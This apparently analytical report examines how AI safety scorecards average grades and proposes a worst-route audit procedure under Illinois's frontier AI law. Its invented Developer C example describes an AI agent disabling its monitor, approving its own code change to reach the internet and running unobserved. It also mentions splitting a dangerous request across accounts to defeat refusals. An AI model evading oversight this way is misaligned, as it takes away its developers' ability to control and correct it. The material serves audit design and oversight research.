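| Existential Safety | 4 | Whether it has a credible plan for controlling very advanced AI |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | How well its whistleblowing policy protects staff |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Whether it publishes the standing instructions it gives its models |

The institute's staff collected evidence on each indicator up to 3 June 2026, mostly from company documents, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain in their own field. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

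Reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators within a domain. One could fail a company over a single terrible indicator while another weights them all equally. The institute wanted the experts to emphasise what they thought most critical, but it acknowledges that this freedom can make grading less consistent. It also keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

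The domains count equally even though some have more indicators. If a reviewer weighs the indicators within a domain evenly, each of the four in Existential Safety makes up 1/24 of that reviewer's overall view, and each of the ten in Information Sharing makes up 1/60. One of those ten is whether the company answered the institute's survey, so answering it can slightly offset the lack of a plan for controlling advanced AI.

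eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* describes the grades as averaged expert assessments. The index is not an audit, and the institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. The invented developer A, whose contractor could copy the weights unnoticed, might therefore get a good grade if its published policies were good.

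### The index regraded by worst domain

The index converts letters to numbers on the American university scale, where a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0, with plus and minus grades in between. This table compares each company's published grade with the grade of its worst domain.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Worst domain | Domains graded F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | 0 |
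| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | 0 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | 1 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | 2 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | 4 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 5 |

Existential Safety is the lowest or joint lowest domain for all nine companies, so regrading by worst domain gives each company its Existential Safety grade and ignores the other five domains. Reviewers found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. A government worried about losing control of advanced AI might accept a grade decided by this one domain, but a hospital choosing a chatbot for its reception desk probably would not. Without Existential Safety, the worst domain grades are C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C-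 for Google DeepMind, D- for Meta and F for the other five companies.

Six of the nine companies now share the lowest grade, similar to the crowding seen with tools that grade medical reviews. Meta, with one F, gets the same grade as Mistral, with five. In the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Meta scored 1.10 and came sixth of eight. It then published a more detailed safety framework, among other changes, and rose to 1.32 and fourth place. Grading by worst domain would hide this progress, because Meta would have had an F both times.

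Between those two editions, OpenAI did slightly worse by its published grade, which fell from C+ to C, but slightly better by its worst domain grade, which rose from D to D+.

A domain grade can still hide a complete failure on one indicator, because it already combines several. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for Risk Assessment, although no company had run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model adds to people's ability to cause harm, on the models that the index covered. Anthropic got a B for governance, although even the leading companies scored at or near zero on parts of their whistleblowing policies, such as standards for investigating a complaint. Guidelight's August 2026 scores have the same weakness. Two companies tied at 2.5, although one of them scored zero on one of six practices.

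Regrading by the worst indicator would overcorrect, because the indicators differ so much in importance. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Refusing to sign may reflect the company's priorities, but it isn't a security gap that someone could use to steal a model.

### Why Anthropic's letters average less than its score

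Anthropic's six letters are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. Converted back into numbers, they average

$$\frac{2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3}{6} = 2.55,$$

but the published score is 2.66. The likely reason is that the letters round scores down. The index uses the values of the letters as grade boundaries, so a company gets the highest letter whose value it reaches. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it gets a C+ because it falls just short of 2.7.

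If the institute rounds the domain scores down in the same way, a domain score of 2.69 also appears as a C+, and converting the letter back gives 2.3. Anthropic's six letters would then fit any average from 2.55 to just under 2.90. All nine published scores fall within the ranges their letters allow, and all are higher than the average of their letters. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, some would probably have been lower than that average.

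The lost decimals can reverse the order of two companies with close scores. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud in the published scores, by 0.88 to 0.87, but averaging the letters puts Alibaba Cloud ahead, by 0.68 to 0.57.

Someone with only the published letters can apply the worst-domain rule exactly but can only approximate the average. Rounding down never puts a lower score above a higher one, so the lowest domain score always gets the lowest letter.

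### A drop of 0.03 and a new letter

OpenAI's grades in three editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* show how much depends on a cut-off. The first row comes from the Summer 2025 edition.

| Edition | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 2.10 | C |
| Winter 2025 | 2.31 | C+ |
| Summer 2026 | 2.28 | C |

Scores of 2.10 and 2.28 get the same letter, but 2.28 and 2.31 get different ones because the boundary is at 2.3. The Summer 2026 report is inconsistent about OpenAI's grade, which is a C in its tables and a C+ in a sentence in its results section. Close scores also got different grades in the winter edition, where DeepSeek got a D for 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for 0.98.

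Very little would have kept OpenAI at C+. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, one reviewer raising one domain by a typical step of 0.3 would have added

$$\frac{0.3}{7 \times 6} \approx 0.007$$

to the overall score. Three such changes would have brought it to 2.30. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so even fewer might have been enough.

Two of the winter reviewers had also left the panel, one new reviewer had joined, and the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Any of these changes could easily explain a difference of 0.03, so it isn't good evidence that OpenAI became less safe. But the averaging does make it hard for any one reviewer to push a company just over a boundary, as New York's inspectors seem to have done for restaurants by giving them scores of 13.

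### SaferAI's weights for safety frameworks

Many frontier AI developers publish a safety framework, which sets out how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 criteria. The criteria have fixed, published weights, so readers can calculate how much any one promise counts.

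Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The criteria belong to four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

One criterion asks whether the company will put development on hold if it can't achieve the safeguards that a dangerous model needs. It makes up 20% of a group of criteria on turning the company's tolerance for risk into practical thresholds. That group makes up 65% of the risk analysis dimension, which makes up 25% of the total. The promise to stop is therefore worth

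$$0.20 \times 0.65 \times 0.25 = 3.25\%$$

of the overall score. Anthropic scored 50% on this criterion, which contributed about 1.6 points to its total. Had it scored zero, its total would have fallen from about 34% to 33%.

In February 2026, after SaferAI's assessment period had closed, Anthropic weakened this promise by releasing a version of its framework that moved away from commitments to pause on its own. One reviewer for the AI Safety Index thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Even so, Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ in Winter 2025 to B- in Summer 2026, because reviewers liked the detail of its definitions and thresholds and its provisions for outside review. They may have been right to, but a reader can't learn from either the B- or the 34% whether the company would stop.

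Protection against theft also has a small weight. The section on containment measures, which are meant to keep outsiders from getting a model's weights, makes up

$$0.35 \times 0.50 \times 0.25 \approx 4.4\%$$

of the total, and thresholds for those measures make up another 1.7%. Two companies, xAI and Naver, scored zero on the containment measures themselves. A perfect framework for preventing theft would have added only 4.4 points to either score.

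Regrading by the weakest dimension puts OpenAI first with 28% and Anthropic second with 21%, although Anthropic has the higher overall score. Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI on governance and treatment but lower on risk analysis. Google DeepMind drops from 20% overall to 11% because of its governance score.

Regrading by the weakest criterion is useless, because all 12 companies get zero. For example, none of them states its risk tolerance entirely in numbers, as a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and call the result an aspirational benchmark. An unmet criterion may be a minor gap or a grave one. Grading by the worst finding requires someone to judge which it is, but SaferAI's percentages measure how well a document covers a topic, not how dangerous an omission is.

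SaferAI's method handles one kind of compensation well. For some criteria, a company can reach the same goal in two ways, and its score is the better of the two. For example, it can provide its own evidence that its containment measures are good enough, or have a strong outside party verify them. The second route works like a compensating control. Averaging the two scores would penalise a company for taking only one route, even though one is enough.

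The scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than its document promises. They also don't measure whether a promised process is any good, so a threshold could score well and still be too high to catch a dangerous model in time. The paper discloses a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third.

A developer's grade can depend as much on what a scorecard measures as on how it combines the results. Stelling and colleagues score Meta's framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%, while the AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. They explain that they looked only at explicit commitments in the frameworks, and Google DeepMind's wording is more discretionary. Other scorecards also credit safety research and reports on individual models.

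### Counting what companies disclose

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers one point for each of 100 disclosure indicators they satisfy, covering the resources used to build a model, the model's properties and its use in society. A developer that reveals nothing about its training data can make up the lost points by describing how it distributes the model. This makes sense if the aim is to measure openness in general, but the total is little help to a researcher who needs the training data.

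*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight promises that 16 companies made to the US government. It divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point for each one where company documents published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%).

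Meta scored 20 of the 30 points, or 67%, but none of the three for the promise to protect model weights. Ten other companies also scored zero on that promise, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points each. If each company's grade were its lowest score on any of the eight promises, Meta and Apple would both get 0% and OpenAI would get 67%. The study gives the average for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits eleven zeros and a top score of two out of three.

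A zero here means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that an auditor found the weights unprotected. Companies have some reason to withhold security details, since these could help a thief. But each of the three indicators was satisfied by at least one company, so some disclosure is possible.

Meta's zero also needs context. At the time, the company released the weights of its main models for anyone to download, so nobody needed to steal those. However, the promise concerned proprietary and unreleased weights, and a company that plans to publish a model still has to protect it until testing is finished. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a related complaint from Mistral, which said the AI Safety Index penalises companies that release their weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. Under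 a worst-finding rule, a criterion that doesn't fit a company could decide its whole grade, so the auditor would have to settle such objections before grading.

Criteria that don't apply can also raise a count. Fourteen companies got all four points for marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models of that kind. Suppose a company has 11 of the 30 points, including these four. Its score is 37%, but leaving out the four irrelevant indicators would reduce it to 7 out of 26, or 27%. Adding easy tests to an audit has the same effect, though here nobody intended it.

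The wording of the promises determined how much each one counts toward the overall score. Public reporting has seven indicators and model weight security has three, because the White House listed more separate things under public reporting. Reporting therefore counts more than twice as much as security, a ratio that the companies and the government never discussed as such.

A strength can also offset a weakness within a single indicator. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour contradicted them, because the promises were too vague to support a stricter standard.

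### Grading models by how often or how cheaply they fail

Tests of AI models produce measurements, so the objection to averaging severity labels doesn't apply to them. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a chatbot by its violation rate, the share of hazardous prompts that it answers in a way that breaks the benchmark's rules. The grades run from poor to excellent, and most depend on how the chatbot's rate compares with a reference system's.

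An overall rate can still hide a high failure rate in one subject. Suppose testers give two models 1,000 prompts in each of ten subjects. The first model gives no bad answers in nine subjects and 200 in the tenth, for an overall rate of 2%. The second gives 25 bad answers in every subject, for a rate of 2.5%. The first model has the better overall rate, but it fails a fifth of the time in one subject, which could be one as serious as biological weapons.

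FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, uses a measure closer to the worst-finding rule. In July 2026 it ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat their safeguards reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. For the weakest model, the cost in its weakest subject was less than half the cost across all subjects.

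The cost of an attack is a suitable measure here because an attacker needs only one method that works. A violation rate is probably more useful to a company whose customers may get harmful answers by accident, because it estimates how often that will happen.

More testing tends to find cheaper ways past a model's safeguards, just as it tends to make the worst finding worse, so FAR.AI tested all four models under identical conditions. It found no reliable way past the safeguards of the two strongest models, so it could give only a minimum cost for them, and they may differ greatly in strength above that minimum. FAR.AI warns that such a result doesn't certify a model as secure, and that its figures assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools.

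FAR.AI also applies the idea to the whole industry, arguing that an attacker refused by one model will try another, so security depends heavily on the available model with the weakest safeguards. This is persuasive when that model is as useful to the attacker as the better protected ones. If it is much less capable, the attacker gains less by defeating its safeguards, and the stronger safeguards on other models still prevent some harm.

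### Why the publishers average

The Future of Life Institute wants to make companies' safety practices visible and comparable, so that damage to their reputation offsets some of the commercial pressure to neglect safety. An average suits this aim because it gives each company a distinct position, and a company in seventh place can try to reach sixth. If six companies share an F, none gains much publicity from a single improvement.

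Another reason is to make progress visible. The institute keeps most of its indicators the same between editions so that readers can follow each company over time. Stelling and colleagues also keep their method fixed and want their percentages to serve as a baseline. Their detailed scoring lets them combine the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these leading practices would score 51%, almost three times the median. This figure, which a single worst grade could not provide, is a good reply to companies that call stricter promises impractical.

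An average can also hide changes in its components. Anthropic's overall score in the AI Safety Index was 2.64 in Summer 2025, then 2.67 and 2.66 in the next two editions. Between the last two, its grade for Information Sharing fell from A- to B+ and its grades for Existential Safety and Safety Frameworks rose, but its overall score changed by only 0.01.

Averaging also limits the effect of reviewers' mistakes, which are likely in this kind of work. The two people who scored the White House promises initially agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. One disputed point changes a company's overall score by about 3 percentage points but its score for weight security by 33.

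Averaging the reviewers' grades within each domain gives most of the protection against one reviewer's error, and it doesn't let a strong domain make up for a weak one. That is a reason to average the reviewers but not the domains. Suppose one of seven reviewers grades a company's worst domain a full letter too harshly. The average for that domain falls by about 0.14 of a letter, and so does the overall result if the worst domain sets the grade. If the index also averages the six domains, the overall result falls by only about 0.02, but good information sharing can then make up for a missing safety plan.

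Grading by the worst domain can also show progress if readers can see the score behind the letter. An F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7, so a company could improve its worst domain from 0.1 to 0.6 and still get an F. Publishing the domain scores to two decimal places would show that improvement without letting higher scores in other domains offset the worst one.

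## Third-party audits of frontier AI developers and the rule that fits them

Scorecards of AI developers depend on what the companies choose to disclose, but from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to show independent auditors much more. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. McDonald Hopkins expects it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*Big tech, meet big oversight*, 2026). Illinois is the first state to mandate such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), although lawmakers modelled much of the Act on California's and New York's laws (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

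### What Illinois auditors have to conclude

The audit covers one section of the Act, which deals mainly with the developer's safety framework. The developer must publish this "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as how the developer secures unreleased model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with that section of the Act. If there are material deviations, the report must describe and explain them and give any recommendations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

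The Act doesn't define "substantially complied" or "material deviation", and its section on audits has no grading scale. Suppose a framework contains 40 commitments, and the developer keeps 39 but breaks the one about securing unreleased weights. An auditor who counts commitments will find 97.5% compliance and may well call that substantial. Another auditor might think the developer hasn't substantially complied, because those weights could be stolen.

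It is also unclear whether a developer can have a material deviation and still substantially comply. In Skadden's summary, the auditor explains deviations if the developer has not substantially complied, which suggests that a material deviation rules out substantial compliance. But the Act calls for material deviations "if applicable", so an auditor could perhaps report one and still reach a favourable conclusion. For financial controls, the PCAOB removed this doubt by making a single material weakness enough for an adverse opinion.

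Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these differ on how to combine findings into an overall conclusion. Given the same findings, an auditor who followed the PCAOB's standards could reach a less favorable conclusion about a developer than one who followed the IIA's more flexible guidance.

The audit's conclusion may matter less in court than to the public. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. An earlier version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly based the amount on the severity of the violation, and penalised a developer for failing to follow its own framework or to have an audit, but not for receiving a bad conclusion. But customers and journalists will probably look for the conclusion first.

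### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal for third-party audits of frontier AI developers comes from Brundage and colleagues. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much time auditors spend and how much they can see.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months, mostly querying one system and reading selected documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
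| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months, with a partial view of the models' internal workings, records of decisions and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, with full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, tampering in the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

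They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible in January 2026. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The Illinois Act's section on audits doesn't specify a level, so a developer could perhaps satisfy it with a fairly light audit.

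Brundage and colleagues give an example of an overall conclusion: the auditor agrees with the company that the risk from its models is currently low. But they include no rule for reaching an overall conclusion from the findings, either in their description of the audit report or in their survey of other industries. The survey covers food safety, consumer products, aviation, penetration testing (hiring experts to attack a computer system with permission) and financial auditing. They do call for research on a standard way to combine different kinds of evidence into "a composite picture of a company's risk profile".

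Their warnings show why a simple average would be a poor choice. They describe four ways in which an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole:

- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
- The company changes a system's settings after the test.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous together.
- The company protects its public service well but leaves the stored weights exposed.

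In the last case, a thief can run the stolen model without any of the safeguards on the public service. Brundage and colleagues write that most of the company's risk can then come from the weaker boundary. At least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

### Why the worst open route should set the grade

Averaging suits harm that strikes at random, but thieves look for weak points. Suppose there are ten ways to steal a model. Nine have a 1% chance of success and the tenth has a 60% chance. A thief who picks one at random succeeds with probability

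$$\frac{9 \times 0.01 + 0.6}{10} = 6.9\%.$$

A thief who knows which route is weakest succeeds 60% of the time, however strong the defences on the other nine are. The average is therefore the risk from a thief who knows nothing about the company's defences, and the maximum is the risk from one who knows them well. Most real thieves are probably somewhere in between, but they can probe the defences before committing to a route, and former staff may already know the weak point.

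The same reasoning applies to a model that tries to get around its developer's controls, a risk that Illinois requires frameworks to cover. A capable model could search for gaps much as a thief does. Nobody chooses the route to an accident, but if one route is much more dangerous than the rest, it still accounts for most of the total risk.

Easy tests also can't dilute a worst-finding grade, so a developer can improve it only by repairing whatever set it.

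The case for grading by the worst route depends on a single success being catastrophic. It is weaker for harm that grows with the number of people affected. For example, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover a risk category that includes emotional dependence on chatbots. A chatbot that makes 2% of its regular users dependent does about twice as much harm as one that makes 1% dependent. An average across users measures this harm well, and auditors have no single open route to find.

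Counting findings can also reveal a pattern. Twelve missed deadlines in different departments may not make a catastrophe possible, but they could show that nobody takes procedures seriously. The auditor should record that pattern as a separate finding and rate its severity, rather than base the grade on the count. A points total is more useful to the developer's managers, who have to decide which repairs to pay for first.

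The most serious rival to the worst-finding rule with escalation is a hybrid rule like the UK's for food hygiene. Under a hybrid, many small problems could lower the grade without the auditor having to explain how they combine. This is simpler than escalation and leaves less to judgement. But a developer could lose marks for paperwork that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and might then spend money on it. A customer buying an ordinary business service could reasonably prefer the hybrid. For catastrophic risk, the worst-finding rule with escalation is better because the auditor has to show how the small findings could lead to harm.

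### Five objections

The worst-finding rule penalises developers who allow thorough audits, so readers need to see the assurance level beside the grade.

Suppose 30% of developers have a critical weakness. A short audit finds it 30% of the time and a long one 80% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. After a clean short audit, the chance that the developer has the weakness anyway is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7} \approx 23\%.$$

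After a clean long audit, it is about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show why "moderate at AAL-2" may be better news than "low at AAL-1". Regulators and large customers could also require a minimum level, so that developers gain nothing by choosing a shorter audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst that could happen. This is true under any aggregation rule, but forgetting it is most dangerous when a single word sums up the audit.

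Severity bargaining, a familiar problem in financial controls, is harder to prevent. Basing the rating on a demonstration helps. If the auditor has copied a dummy file the size of the model out of the building, the developer has less room to dispute whether theft is possible. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions, with those responses documented and, where appropriate, included in the final record. A second auditor could also rate the deciding finding without knowing the first rating. These safeguards won't stop all the bargaining, but neither would averaging, because developers would argue about weights and the choice of tests instead.

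To be fair to a company that relies on several imperfect layers of protection, the auditor should rate the risk that remains after all the layers on a route to harm. That rating can also be worse than the ratings of the parts. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in one conversation but help when a user splits the task into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. Brundage and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this and that it has since happened in practice.

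The rule would also put many developers in the same grade, but publishing the rating for each route would restore most of the lost detail. This wouldn't solve the political risk that a government that can't act against every developer at once may be tempted to soften the definition of "critical". It would do better to keep the definition and act first against the developers with the most routes rated critical.

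Developers may choose lenient auditors, and the worst-finding rule makes leniency more valuable because a single generous rating can change the result. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids making payment depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may expect to lose next year's contract after a harsh report.

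Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and want research into payment models that avoid it. They note that other fields often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point where one client threatens its independence. Frontier AI may have too few companies for auditors to stay below those thresholds. An auditor with six equal clients and no other business would get about 17% of its fees from each. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on all developers. Until something like that exists, auditor leniency is the most serious weakness of a worst-finding grade. An average would only partly help, because an auditor who wants to please a client can be generous on every test.

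### A procedure for the overall grade

The procedure below combines existing practices with some new steps. It is a proposal, and nobody has tried it on a real developer.

| Step | What the auditor does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the routes to catastrophic harm and defines the ratings before seeing the evidence | Brundage and colleagues want predefined criteria; listing routes is new reasoning |
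| 2 | Assigns each finding to every route that it weakens | New reasoning, influenced by the attack paths in penetration tests |
| 3 | Rates the risk left on each route after all the layers of protection | New reasoning, from the arithmetic of layers |
| 4 | Raises a rating where findings or routes combine into something worse | The PCAOB's rule on combined deficiencies, extended to routes |
| 5 | Gives the developer the rating of its worst open route | The PCAOB's and Cochrane's rules; applying them to AI developers is new reasoning |
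| 6 | Publishes the grade with its date, coverage, assurance level and a profile by area | Brundage and colleagues for scope and level; Cochrane's practice for the profile |
| 7 | Closes a finding only after verifying the repair, and withdraws a rating when its assumptions fail | The defence scheme's closing assessments; Brundage and colleagues for withdrawal |

The Illinois Act's definition of catastrophic risk is a reasonable starting point for the first step. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The auditor should add theft of the model's weights, which the definition doesn't list separately, because a thief could use the model for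 any of these.

Each route then gets one of four ratings.

| Rating | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Critical | Nothing would reliably stop a capable attacker or model from causing a catastrophe. |
| High | Some protection remains, but the auditor has good reason to doubt that it would hold. |
| Moderate | The remaining protection held in realistic tests, but other weaknesses leave less margin for error. |
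| Low | The auditor found only minor weaknesses. |

A route that could lead only to lesser harm gets a rating one level lower, so it can never be rated critical. A finding that doesn't weaken any route appears in the profile but doesn't affect the grade.

If the auditor couldn't test a route for lack of time or money, the statement of coverage should say so. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about that route. Otherwise, a developer with a critical weakness could protect its grade by refusing access. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of adverse inference, which auditors already make in other fields.

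### One developer under the procedure and under an average

Developer C, another invented company, does much of its programming with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An auditor runs 40 tests and records seven findings.

| Finding | Route | Severity alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contractors' accounts stay open after their contracts end. | Theft of the weights | Moderate |
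| 2. Nobody reviews the log of who reads the weights. | Theft of the weights | Moderate |
| 3. A filter misses some dangerous requests in one language. | Help with a biological weapon | Moderate |
| 4. Agents can approve their own changes to the company's code. | Loss of control | Moderate |
| 5. Agents can edit the settings of the program that monitors them. | Loss of control | Moderate |
| 6. No staff watch the agents at weekends. | Loss of control | Low |
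| 7. A report about a new model came out nine days late. | None | Low |

If moderate counts as 2 and low as 1, C's average severity is 12/40, or 0.3. That is well below "low", so C looks excellent. Its worst finding is only moderate.

The auditor now looks at each route as a whole. On the theft route, C blocks large transfers out of its network, and former contractors can't enter the building. The auditor repeatedly tries and fails to get a large dummy file out, so it rates the route moderate. On the weapons route, a second filter checks the model's answers and catches everything that got past the first, so the auditor rates that route moderate too.

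The third route is much worse. Working on an isolated copy of C's systems, the auditor shows that an agent can switch off its monitor on a Friday evening and give itself internet access by approving its own code change. It can then run unobserved until Monday. C's own tests show that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks. Nothing on the route would reliably stop a catastrophe, so its rating is critical, which makes C's overall grade critical too.

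C can improve its result by fixing findings 4 and 5, which means requiring a person to approve code changes and moving the monitor out of the agents' reach. It could instead fix the other five findings, most of which are simpler.

| Measure | First result | After fixing findings 4 and 5 | After fixing the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Worst single finding | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
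| Worst route | Critical | Moderate | Critical |

If the auditor averages the findings, C gets its best grade by fixing the five whose repair would leave the dangerous route open. Weekend staff wouldn't close that route, because they would be watching a monitor that the agent had switched off. Grading by the worst single finding gives C no reason to prefer one set of repairs to the other. Only grading by route rewards the repair that prevents the catastrophe.

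The auditor should check whether the two remaining moderate routes are connected before giving an overall grade of moderate. If one administrator's password could disable both the block on transfers and the second filter, the auditor should rate both routes high. If the auditor finds no such connection, the grade stays moderate.

The procedure would be harder in practice than in the example. A real auditor might not think of the weekend attack, or might list the three findings in separate chapters written by different specialists. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to coordinate specialist teams and take responsibility for the whole audit, and that person would need to trace each route from start to finish. Two auditors might also draw the routes differently. Before anyone relies on the grades, it would be worth having two teams audit the same developer separately to see how often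 they agree.

### Publishing and closing the findings

Suppose C's grade applies to 31 March. C makes the changes for findings 4 and 5 on 20 March, and the auditor retests them on 14 April. The published grade would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Overall grade | Critical on 31 March |
| Assurance level | AAL-2 |
| Coverage | Three routes tested; theft from a supplier's data centre not tested for lack of time |
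| Profile by area | Theft of the weights: moderate. Weapons: moderate. Loss of control: critical. Reporting: low |
| Update | Loss of control retested on 14 April and now low; overall grade moderate for the tested routes |

C made its repair before 31 March, but the repair doesn't count for that date because the auditor verified it later. When an outside review of OpenAI appeared in October 2026, the evaluators had not verified the fixes the company reported. A prompt retest and a visible update are fairer to the developer than accepting its word would be to everyone else.

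Such updates are especially important when audits are annual, because a grade could otherwise be wrong for most of a year. If C gives its agents a new tool in May, the April rating should lapse until someone has tested the new setup. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the timing to the subject, with a full review of governance once or twice a year, extra reviews after events such as a new release, and automatic monitoring of settings that change constantly. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

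Publishing a critical rating could also attract attackers. In Illinois, a developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The worst finding may therefore be redacted, but an overall grade of "critical" would still warn customers without explaining how to break in. If even naming the route would help an attacker, the auditor could tell the regulator immediately and withhold the name from the public until a fixed deadline for the repair, but the grade should still appear on time.

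### Using the grade in Illinois

The procedure wouldn't replace the conclusion that Illinois requires, because a developer can comply with its framework and still be unsafe. C's framework might say that staff will review the agents' permissions once a year. If they did the review in January and missed the problem, C may have followed its framework and still have a critical route. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing rules contain few substantive safety standards, so an audit of compliance partly measures how much a company promised, and a developer with a vague framework has less to violate.

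The auditor should therefore give two conclusions, one about compliance and one about the worst open route. The route ratings can go in the required assessment of internal controls. The two conclusions may also cover different periods. A developer that ignored its framework from January to June and then repaired everything could have a good grade in December, but it would be odd to say it had substantially complied that year.

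A workable definition for the compliance conclusion would be that a developer has not substantially complied if any deviation left a route high or critical during the year. The auditor would then mention C's late report as a deviation, but it wouldn't decide the conclusion. The definition also needs to cover conduct that defeats the audit itself, such as publishing false statements about safety or withholding records, because this could matter even if no route turned out to be open.

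Illinois can settle the wording soon after the first audits begin. The state's emergency management agency must report to the legislature and the governor by 1 January 2029 and every year after that, and it can recommend changes to the Act. By the first deadline, it should have some audit reports to compare. If two auditors have reached opposite conclusions about similar deviations, the agency will have a reason to ask for a definition.
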